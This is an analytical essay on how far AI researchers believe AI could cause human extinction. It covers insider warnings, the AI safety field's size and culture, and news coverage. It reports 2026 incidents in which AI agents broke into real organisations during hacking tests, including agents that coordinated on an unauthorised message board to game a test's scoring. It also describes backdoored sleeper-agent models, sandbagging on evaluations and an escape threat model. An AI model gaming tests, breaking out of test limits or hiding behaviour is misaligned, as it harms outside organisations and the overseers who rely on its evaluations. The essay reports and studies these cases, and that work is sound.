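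Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had worked at Google DeepMind, then called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no estimate for literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former researchers. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post.

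Some of these estimates are more alarming than survey results that look similar. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 47% of respondents put the chance of either extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, with no time limit. Coxon and Hubinger put the chance of extinction alone at about 10% within ten years. Someone who expects a 10% chance of disaster over several centuries could agree with the 47% and still find Coxon and Hubinger's estimates far too high.

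Coxon's statement about his colleagues is weaker than it seems, because someone can believe that AI "could" kill everyone while putting the chance at one in a thousand. The statement also covers only the period to the end of the decade, which was about four years away, while the figures that he and Hubinger gave cover ten years.

The replies also cannot show how common such beliefs are inside the companies. Zeteo set out to find people who were sounding the alarm, and employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to join in. Wang and Turner know their colleagues, so their accounts deserve some trust, but people tend to talk most with those who share their concerns. Coxon, Hubinger, Wolfe and Nanda, who gave warnings in September, had also signed the July statement, so adding the two groups together would count them twice. An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies would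 measure how common the beliefs are, but nobody appears to have published one.

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a large group of AI agents pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

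In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now argues that an extra year or two would be useful because there is something to study. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access. The plan is much milder than the 2023 letter or the ban proposed in 2025 because it would allow training to continue.

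### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of using talk of catastrophe as advertising, since a product that could cause one sounds very powerful. A related accusation is regulatory capture, in which established companies encourage rules that they can easily follow and their competitors can't. Amodei mentions both accusations in his essay.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's fear is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing that its competitors would have to adopt. He also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because governments place them in banks, but he expects that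 evaluators working at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its salaries would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

Employees answer that they are simply frightened. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival, and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". That is easy to write, and Zeteo asked whether he would still do it once the shares are on sale. Resigning is a greater sacrifice. Coxon left a very well-paid job to accuse his employer of recklessness, which is hard to explain as marketing.

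AI companies may exploit the fear of catastrophe for marketing, but they did not invent it. The best evidence for this comes from people with nothing to sell. In the Expert Survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Many of those who gave such answers worked at universities, and their names were not attached to their answers.

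Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, emphasizes existential risk. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, writes that Anthropic wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds only brief mentions of existential risk and concludes that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". American law requires companies to warn investors about important risks, so a warning shows little about the company's motives. But if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was not using the risk of extinction to sell its shares.

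The charge of regulatory capture could be true even if Amodei believes every word of his essay, because he could still favour rules that suit Anthropic. It therefore makes sense to judge the proposals separately from the warning. Some people who share his fears also distrust the companies' plans. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that "their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'". He thinks the companies exaggerate how much competition prevents them from slowing down on their own.

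Companies that oppose restrictions also have commercial interests. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, published a letter, organised by Microsoft, defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on such models. The signers argue that more people can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed ones would also be dangerous. Many of these companies would profit from wide use of open models, but that does not make the argument wrong.

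### LeCun's dissent

LeCun has made the charge of regulatory capture more bluntly than Karpf. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 organisations. When a US senator called for urgent regulation in response, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun was then at Meta, which had released many open models, and has since founded a company that works on a different kind of AI.

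But his disagreement with the worried researchers is mainly technical. He argues that language models learn too little about the physical world and plan too poorly to reach human-level intelligence, so people have time to develop something better. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI that pursues the goals they set, within limits they choose, much as they gradually made jet engines safe.

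Events in 2026 have weakened parts of this case. Language models now do advanced mathematics and a growing share of AI research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are close to a dead end. LeCun can reply that none of this requires much understanding of the physical world. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an AI company's models can go well beyond the limits their developers intended. But it happened during a test for which people had switched off some of the safeguards, as some observers told the Associated Press, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. LeCun could therefore treat it as the kind of engineering failure that developers learn to prevent, while Amodei fears that a more capable system would not give them time to learn.

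## The AI safety research field and its critics

Several of the people who warned of extinction in September 2026, including Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda, study AI safety for a living. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as Veiga recalls, but almost nobody worked on the problem full time for the next half-century.

### From mailing lists to government institutes

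Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded one of the field's first organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened at about the same time. Members of the two institutes argued on mailing lists for years, and Bostrom drew on their ideas for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the subject much better known.

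Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to think clearly, and the community that formed around them on the blog LessWrong became known as rationalists. During the 2010s this community increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, which brought in donors and young people looking for careers that would do the most good. People worried about AGI also helped start the industry that is trying to build it. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind was the first company that openly set out to build AGI.

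*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote, gave ordinary machine learning researchers problems they could work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is how people can supervise a system whose work they can't fully check.

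*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, and the opening of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. It also records a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, that produced principles signed by several thousand AI researchers. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called the AI safety field "nascent" and noted that it had no conference of its own, only workshops at the big AI conferences.

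AI companies already had their own safety teams by 2023, when Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. The European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. That same year, the Future of Humanity Institute closed and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical research to advocacy.

### How large the field is

The most detailed count of people working on AI safety, from September 2025, lists 68 active organisations that do technical safety research and 45 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. It puts the total at about 1,100 full-time posts, up from about 400 in 2022. The analyst found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on safety.

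The count is rough, and Apart Research appears on the list twice. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, although the list gives it 25 posts. The biggest gap is probably in universities, because the count leaves out academics who study safety but do not belong to a safety organisation. Roytburg and Miller's data suggest that there are many of them. Across twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found 9,634 people who had written on safety but not on AI ethics. Most were occasional contributors, as only 1,233 had published more than one paper in the collection.

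Counts of papers vary even more. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the research centre CSET, trained a classifier to find safety articles among English-language research of all kinds. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's newer *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives no world total, but it counts 11,829 articles with American authors and puts them at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years and puts them at roughly a tenth of AI research, which would make safety's share about 3%.

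A narrower count from 2026 used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every paper accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and to separate work on advanced or misaligned AI from work on fairness, reliability and false statements by chatbots.

| What the count covers | Period | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language articles of all kinds, broad definition | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
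| Twelve conferences, papers with safety terms and no ethics terms | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Three conferences, narrow definition | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| The same three conferences, latest year only | 2026 (incomplete) | 999 | 8.3% |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 24, partly because three conferences publish only a small part of all AI research and partly because of what counts as safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work meant to make AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Papers on a driverless car that misreads a dirty road sign or on removing bias from credit scoring would qualify, so the 56,000 papers are not all about catastrophe. A paper on whether competition between AI companies makes extinction more likely probably would not qualify, because the definition tends to exclude work on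 public policy.

Both ETO's count and the narrow one show fast growth, but the rate also depends on the definition. Under ETO's broad definition, the number of articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. The narrow count grew from 9 papers in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, and safety's share of the conference papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

Funding is harder to total because companies and universities rarely report their safety spending separately. The acknowledgements in the conference papers give a partial picture, in which Open Philanthropy is by far the most common charitable funder. It appears in 120 papers, about 5% of the total, compared with 10 for the next most common, the Long-Term Future Fund.

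### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the common assumption that safety research is mainly about extinction. They think this assumption could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the extinction forecasts to oppose safety measures in general.

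To find out what the research covers, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and added papers connected to eleven influential ones. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk each addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example an image classifier that fails because some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest of the eight groups covers undesirable behaviour by AI systems and includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

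The search terms explain some of this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard word for a system that copes with noisy data. They acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and similar forums, where much of the writing on extinction appears. Their review is good evidence that a large body of safety engineering has little to do with extinction, but it can't show what the people who call themselves the AI safety community mostly work on. The narrow conference count is better evidence of that. Its largest topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 papers are mainly about AI that schemes or deceives.

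### Studying a catastrophe that has not happened

Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety researchers have the unusual difficulty of getting little feedback on whether their methods work, because some of the harms they hope to prevent may only appear in the future. Aircraft engineers can examine wreckage, but researchers asking how AI might escape human control can only study parts of the problem.

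Researchers can start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. For example, a company trains a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, the system behaves well in testing, it then gains access to money and computers, and people fail to shut it down in time. Writing out the steps helps researchers see what to look for and makes them less likely to believe a scenario just because it is a good story. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of only about 6%. But many different sequences could end in the same disaster, so the total risk is not necessarily small just because one sequence is unlikely.

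Researchers can then test whether a model could carry out one of the steps. For example, they might give it hacking tools and a simulated company network and record how far it gets. A successful break-in proves that the model has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the same model might have done better with other tools or instructions, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform.

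Such a test measures what a model can do when asked, but many threat models depend on what it would do unasked. Some researchers therefore try to produce the feared behaviour on a small scale. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. The model kept inserting the flaws after standard safety training, which showed that hidden behaviour can survive such training. Because the researchers had trained the model to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

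### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, AI systems had left their test environments and attacked outsiders only in thought experiments and staged trials. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking skills. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to Veiga.

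In August, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. In Anthropic's cases, people had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic itself judged in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

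These incidents show that current AI agents can break into real organisations and sometimes do so when nobody wants them to. The Hugging Face case also shows that large numbers of agents can act together in ways their developers did not plan. Anyone whose confidence depended on AI systems staying within the limits of a test has good reason to reconsider.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence about the later steps of the threat model. The tests called for hacking, so even a perfectly obedient model might have attacked a real server by mistake if it believed it was in a simulation. Such a mistake would not explain the message board, or Anthropic's finding that its models disregarded signs that the targets were real. Still, trying to do well on a test is a short-term aim, and nothing in these accounts points to a lasting plan to gain power. People also kept the ability to intervene, since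 Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the break-ins, judged that AI systems showed early signs of some of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that could enable it. The break-ins make those early signs much harder to dismiss, but they do not prove that AI has reached that level.

Two people can agree on the facts of the Hugging Face incident and still reasonably differ on how much it should change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because that depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose one person put the chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thought such break-ins twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The incident should raise their odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Someone who had always expected careless agents to escape from badly configured tests,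 whether or not catastrophe was coming, has no reason to change their estimate.

### What leaders of the field believe

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend and published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%.

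The closest question in the 2023 Expert Survey was about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. The summit's median is five times as high, but its question did not name AI as the cause, so the answers also cover nuclear war and engineered diseases. People also read "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be a bad future.

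The choice of respondents matters more than the wording. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and they warn that this group probably over-represents those who already think these risks deserve special attention. One researcher in the field guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The researcher said the summit had picked people who shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading members of the same circle, and then presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had largely decided which essays were prominent, and that many people would have formed their views well before reading any.

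On average, the respondents slightly favoured spending less of the community's effort on the danger of AI systems seizing power by themselves, while 73% wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources.

### Does the work create the worry?

People in AI safety may worry more than other AI researchers because of what they have learned, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. The second process alone can produce a large difference. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 young researchers worry about extinction, and 5% of the worried and 0.5% of the others go into AI safety. The field gains 200 worried people and 30 unworried ones, so 87% of them are worried, compared with 40% of the original group, although nobody has changed their mind.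 The share would be even higher if members who stopped worrying tended to leave.

Selection of this kind is probably strong. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* notes that many members came to the field through effective altruism. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) imagine a typical path in which a computer science student joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and decides to spend a career on the risks of AI. A student on that path becomes concerned before doing any research.

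Studying AI risk also seems to have made some people concerned. MIRI's staff set out to hasten superhuman AI and became alarmed only after several years. Most newcomers at the Harvard event became more worried, though the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project barely changed their views. Learning about the arguments seems to persuade some people, but these cases can't show how many.

A better test would recruit several hundred new machine learning researchers, record their estimates, and question them again every year, including those who try safety research and then give it up. No such study appears to exist. It may be getting easier, because the field now draws more people from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the narrow conference count had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.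 Many of the newer authors probably came to safety as an interesting technical subject, so their views would reveal more than those of summit guests about how safety research affects what people believe.

The worried researchers could still be right, even though people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field. Most cancer researchers presumably thought cancer was important before they began, and nobody rejects their findings for that reason. But other doctors can test a cancer treatment on patients, and there is no comparable way to test an estimate of a 25% chance of disaster by 2100. The field's high estimates should therefore count for less than its experiments, which people who are less worried can repeat.

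### A close-knit community

Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. For instance, career advice organisations bring students into the field as researchers, and their papers later convince other students that the work matters.

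Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruism and related causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues note that its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how governments think about AI.

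*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the same study to warn that the community could become a monoculture because it relies heavily on trust and reputation, uses its own jargon and has an outsized influence on policy for a small group. It proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders could challenge it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a related criticism, that the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism encouraged uniform opinions and shut out people who did not belong.

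This criticism bears directly on claims about expert agreement. If 59 people have read the same books and argued on the same forums, their estimates are not 59 independent judgements, and a mistake in the books could affect nearly all of them. It might be more realistic to treat the estimates as a handful of shared opinions.

Defenders can reply that the community's norms are meant to prevent groupthink. Campos and Schiff list openness to inconvenient truths and high standards for argument among its values. The summit survey gives the defenders some support, since answers ranging from 5% to 95% don't look like those of a group repeating one opinion. But no one in the survey answered below 5%, the median among AI researchers overall, so the views of roughly half the wider field were missing.

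Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world outside universities, but may have lost some of its strengths. The rise in conference papers suggests that part of the field is now returning to academia, since conference reviewers need not share the field's assumptions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue only that people need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims. An account of how a belief spread can't settle whether it is true. The same kind of study of sceptics would be useful, because they too have colleagues, employers and reputations to think of.

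### Do speculative risks crowd out present harms?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI safety has put existential, long-term and speculative risks ahead of more immediate risks that fall unequally on different groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The full argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, that the field spends them on disasters that may never happen, and that people already harmed by biased or intrusive systems have to wait. Engineers sometimes complain in return that AI ethics' calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

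AI safety and AI ethics researchers work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers into safety, ethics or a mixture, and looked at who wrote papers together. By their measure, 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. But 51% of the 4,564 authors in this network, all of whom had written at least two of the papers, had used terms from both fields. The division between committed safety and ethics researchers may therefore be deep without involving about half of the people who publish regularly on either subject.

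Safety research could be separate from ethics research without crowding it out, that is, without making it shrink or grow more slowly. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so ethics research is still common at the conferences. These totals can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in safety.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only academic researchers now give attention to ethics and bias, and that just 4% of AI companies' papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. The figure for academic papers was only 6%. The paper attributes the companies' neglect to the race to sell AI products. Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for why a company would neglect medical errors while hurrying to release more powerful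 models.

The field's small size also weakens the distraction argument. Even on ETO's broad definition, which includes work on bias, safety makes up only 2–3% of AI research. Someone who wants more researchers to study present harms could recruit them from the other 97%. The argument is stronger for scarcer resources, such as a minister's time or front-page space. Experiments have tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public.

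Many safety researchers would add that some of their work serves both purposes. A method for seeing why a model refused someone a loan could also help testers detect whether a model is deceiving them, and Roytburg and Miller pair several such topics from the two fields. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that safety research has widened in response to its critics and now includes more work on governance and on the larger systems in which people use AI. Even with better shared methods, a researcher who thinks that AI could kill everyone within ten years will still choose different projects from one who thinks the main danger is unfair treatment by employers and the police.

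Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want research on existential risk to continue, but as part of the longer tradition of engineering safety, alongside work on aircraft and medicines, partly because they think people from outside the present community would bring new ideas to it. The break-ins of 2026 fit that approach well, because companies need to keep AI agents out of other people's computers whether or not anyone fears extinction, and the same precautions would matter in most accounts of how AI could escape human control.

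## How news reports and officials describe the disagreement

Few people outside the field read surveys of AI researchers. Most learn what experts think from journalists and politicians, who have to fit many answers to several questions into a sentence or two.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Scientific American reported that when the results appeared in January 2024, headline writers turned this into a claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording suggests researchers agreed on 5%, but 5% was the median of widely varying answers. The magazine's own summary accurately stated that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

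The technology news site Decrypt reported that about 5% of experts see a high chance of extinction, which is false by any ordinary standard. The 5% was the median probability that respondents gave, and Decrypt turned it into a share of people, the same mistake that International Business Times later made with the Delphi study. If 100 researchers all answer 5%, the median is 5% and none of them sees a high chance. Decrypt's readers could reasonably have concluded that only one researcher in twenty was seriously worried, but about one respondent in four put the chance of extinction above one in six.

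The headline of Scientific American's article states as fact that the survey "exaggerates apocalyptic risks", while the line below it suggests only that the survey "may have been biased". The headline's claim can't be confirmed, because nobody knows how large the risks are. The article quotes three AI researchers and a communications researcher who criticise the survey or the movement that helped fund it. Only Katja Grace, who ran the survey, defends it.

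Coverage of the University College London survey erred in the other direction. Karanam puts the finding that 3% of researchers were *most* worried about existential risk under the heading "What worries AI researchers? Not human extinction." But researchers can worry about a risk without it being their greatest worry. Only 0.9% of the answers concerned fraud, and hardly anybody would conclude from this that researchers aren't worried about fraud.

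### How much of the news concerns extinction

The best available count suggests that warnings from AI "doomers" make up a small part of AI news, although Karanam also writes that headlines have been "full of" them. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They could download only 42,853, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. An AI model, GPT-4o, then picked out 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described harm from AI. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand to create categories, and the model sorted the rest.

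| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (job losses, election manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, effects on mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive or violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, and seven times as many mentioned a societal one. Existential risk appeared in less than 3% of all the articles the team downloaded, including those that described no harm.

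The exact percentages are only moderately reliable. When the researchers checked the model's labels on the hand-sorted sample, about 15% were plainly wrong, though errors of that size could hardly produce a sevenfold gap. The paywalls may matter more, since they excluded much of the reporting that politicians and investors read. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as one that few people opened.

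Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than those on the left, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same three researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets used unsafe AI to mean systems that could annihilate humankind, while left-leaning ones meant unreliable systems with guardrails that users can easily break. This contrast comes from examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. Both sides also connected AI to existing political disputes, with the right fearing that the government would make AI "woke" and the left fearing that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

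The general tone of AI news is favourable. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament by Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, used software to rate the tone of 293,729 mainstream articles published up to July 2025, and fewer than 30% were negative. Many of the positive headlines were about start-ups winning investment or prizes, so the overall tone is little guide to how journalists cover the risk of extinction. The study found more alarm among "unverified sources", websites that fact-checkers suspect of spreading falsehoods. But one of its examples is The Nation, a long-established American magazine, so the division between the two groups is rough.

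Vague wording may mislead readers about expert opinion more than the amount of coverage does. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT's release, warnings became more common in the news and journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining which ones. Academics do this too. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, begin by asserting a "broad consensus that AI presents risks". That is true of fraud, which is already happening, but a reader who has extinction in mind will take it for a much stronger claim. Hoes and Gilardi do immediately mention considerable disagreement about the nature of the risks.

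Nobody appears to have repeated the count of extinction stories for the period since October 2024. Meanwhile, AI has become a common news topic. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found AI in about 10% of all stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change in about 2%.

### Whom journalists quote

For years, most of the people who warned of extinction in British newspapers were not AI researchers. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, reviewed about 200 articles from 2007 to June 2023 that used both terms. The recurring names were the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, from 2015, Elon Musk. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton became prominent only in 2023. A long-time reader could therefore have thought that only outsiders worried about AI, and then been surprised by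 Hinton.

More recent reporting focuses heavily on people in the industry. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Journalists tended to call these people "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and they usually presented academics as sceptics. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and one newspaper over three months is a narrow sample. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a commercial study of 12,000 articles from 2025, similarly reports that Sam Altman and Musk, neither of whom is an AI researcher, together received 60% of the coverage of AI leaders.

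An article's sources seem to affect its tone. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) analysed 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, published in the year before the generative AI boom. Coverage was cautious on the whole, but more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools. An article about extinction that quotes only frightened employees could be similarly one-sided.

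These studies examined harms, tone and sources, but none appears to have counted how often articles about AI risk mention that experts disagree. That would be the most useful figure for judging how well the press describes expert opinion.

### False balance and false consensus

Journalists create false balance when they give a minority view as much room as the majority view, which makes a settled question look open. Climate change is the usual example, because for years many reporters paired a climate scientist with somebody who denied that people were warming the planet. The opposite mistake, false consensus, is to present a contested view as what the experts think.

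Readers can recognise either mistake only if they know how the experts divide, and on AI this depends on the question. An article that quotes one worried and one unworried researcher at equal length could therefore be accurate on one question and misleading on another.

| Question the reader thinks the article answers | Experts on the worried side | Effect of equal room |
|---|---|---|
| Is there at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment? | 47% (2023 Expert Survey) | Roughly fair |
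| Should AI safety research have a higher priority? | 70% (2023 Expert Survey) | Too much room for the unworried |
| Is existential risk your greatest worry about AI? | 3% (University College London) | Far too much room for the worried |

The same article could be fair, or falsely balanced in either direction, depending on which question it is judged on. A critic who accuses a newspaper of false balance therefore has to say first which question they mean.

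Giving opposing views equal coverage also tends to favour people at the extremes, because their arguments are livelier. A television producer might invite Roman Yampolskiy, who considers catastrophe almost certain, and Yann LeCun, who all but rules it out. Viewers would correctly learn that experts disagree, but they might also conclude that the field consists of two hostile camps, because they would not hear from anyone near the Expert Survey's median, who thinks disaster unlikely but would like more work on preventing it.

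### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

The usual labels strengthen that impression. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and mostly critics use the word. "Effective accelerationists" want rapid development and consider the risks minimal. Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues sorted public discussion of generative AI into four narratives, including these two outlooks. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises the narratives and calls a third one "real, immediate societal risks", which implies that existential risks are not real.

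Labels can also carry an accusation. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that journalists seldom mention the billionaires who paid for the spread of "AI doomerism". Asking who funds a campaign is reasonable, but "doomerism" and "panic" also imply that the fear is unjustified, and the funding can't settle whether it is.

The main problem with both labels is that they tie a forecast to a policy. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". His forecast would make him a doomer, yet he chose to help oversee a company that is trying to build the technology. The labels also don't fit the many respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey who expected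 AI to turn out well but still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates: how to build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker, and its ethics, particularly whether to slow or speed up its development. One interviewee found words like "catastrophic" so alarming that "I switch off completely". Those who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress its benefits or its risks, but not both. Yet in the survey by Luye Bao's team, the largest group of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. People may simplify mixed views in conversation, or the two studies may have reached different kinds of people.

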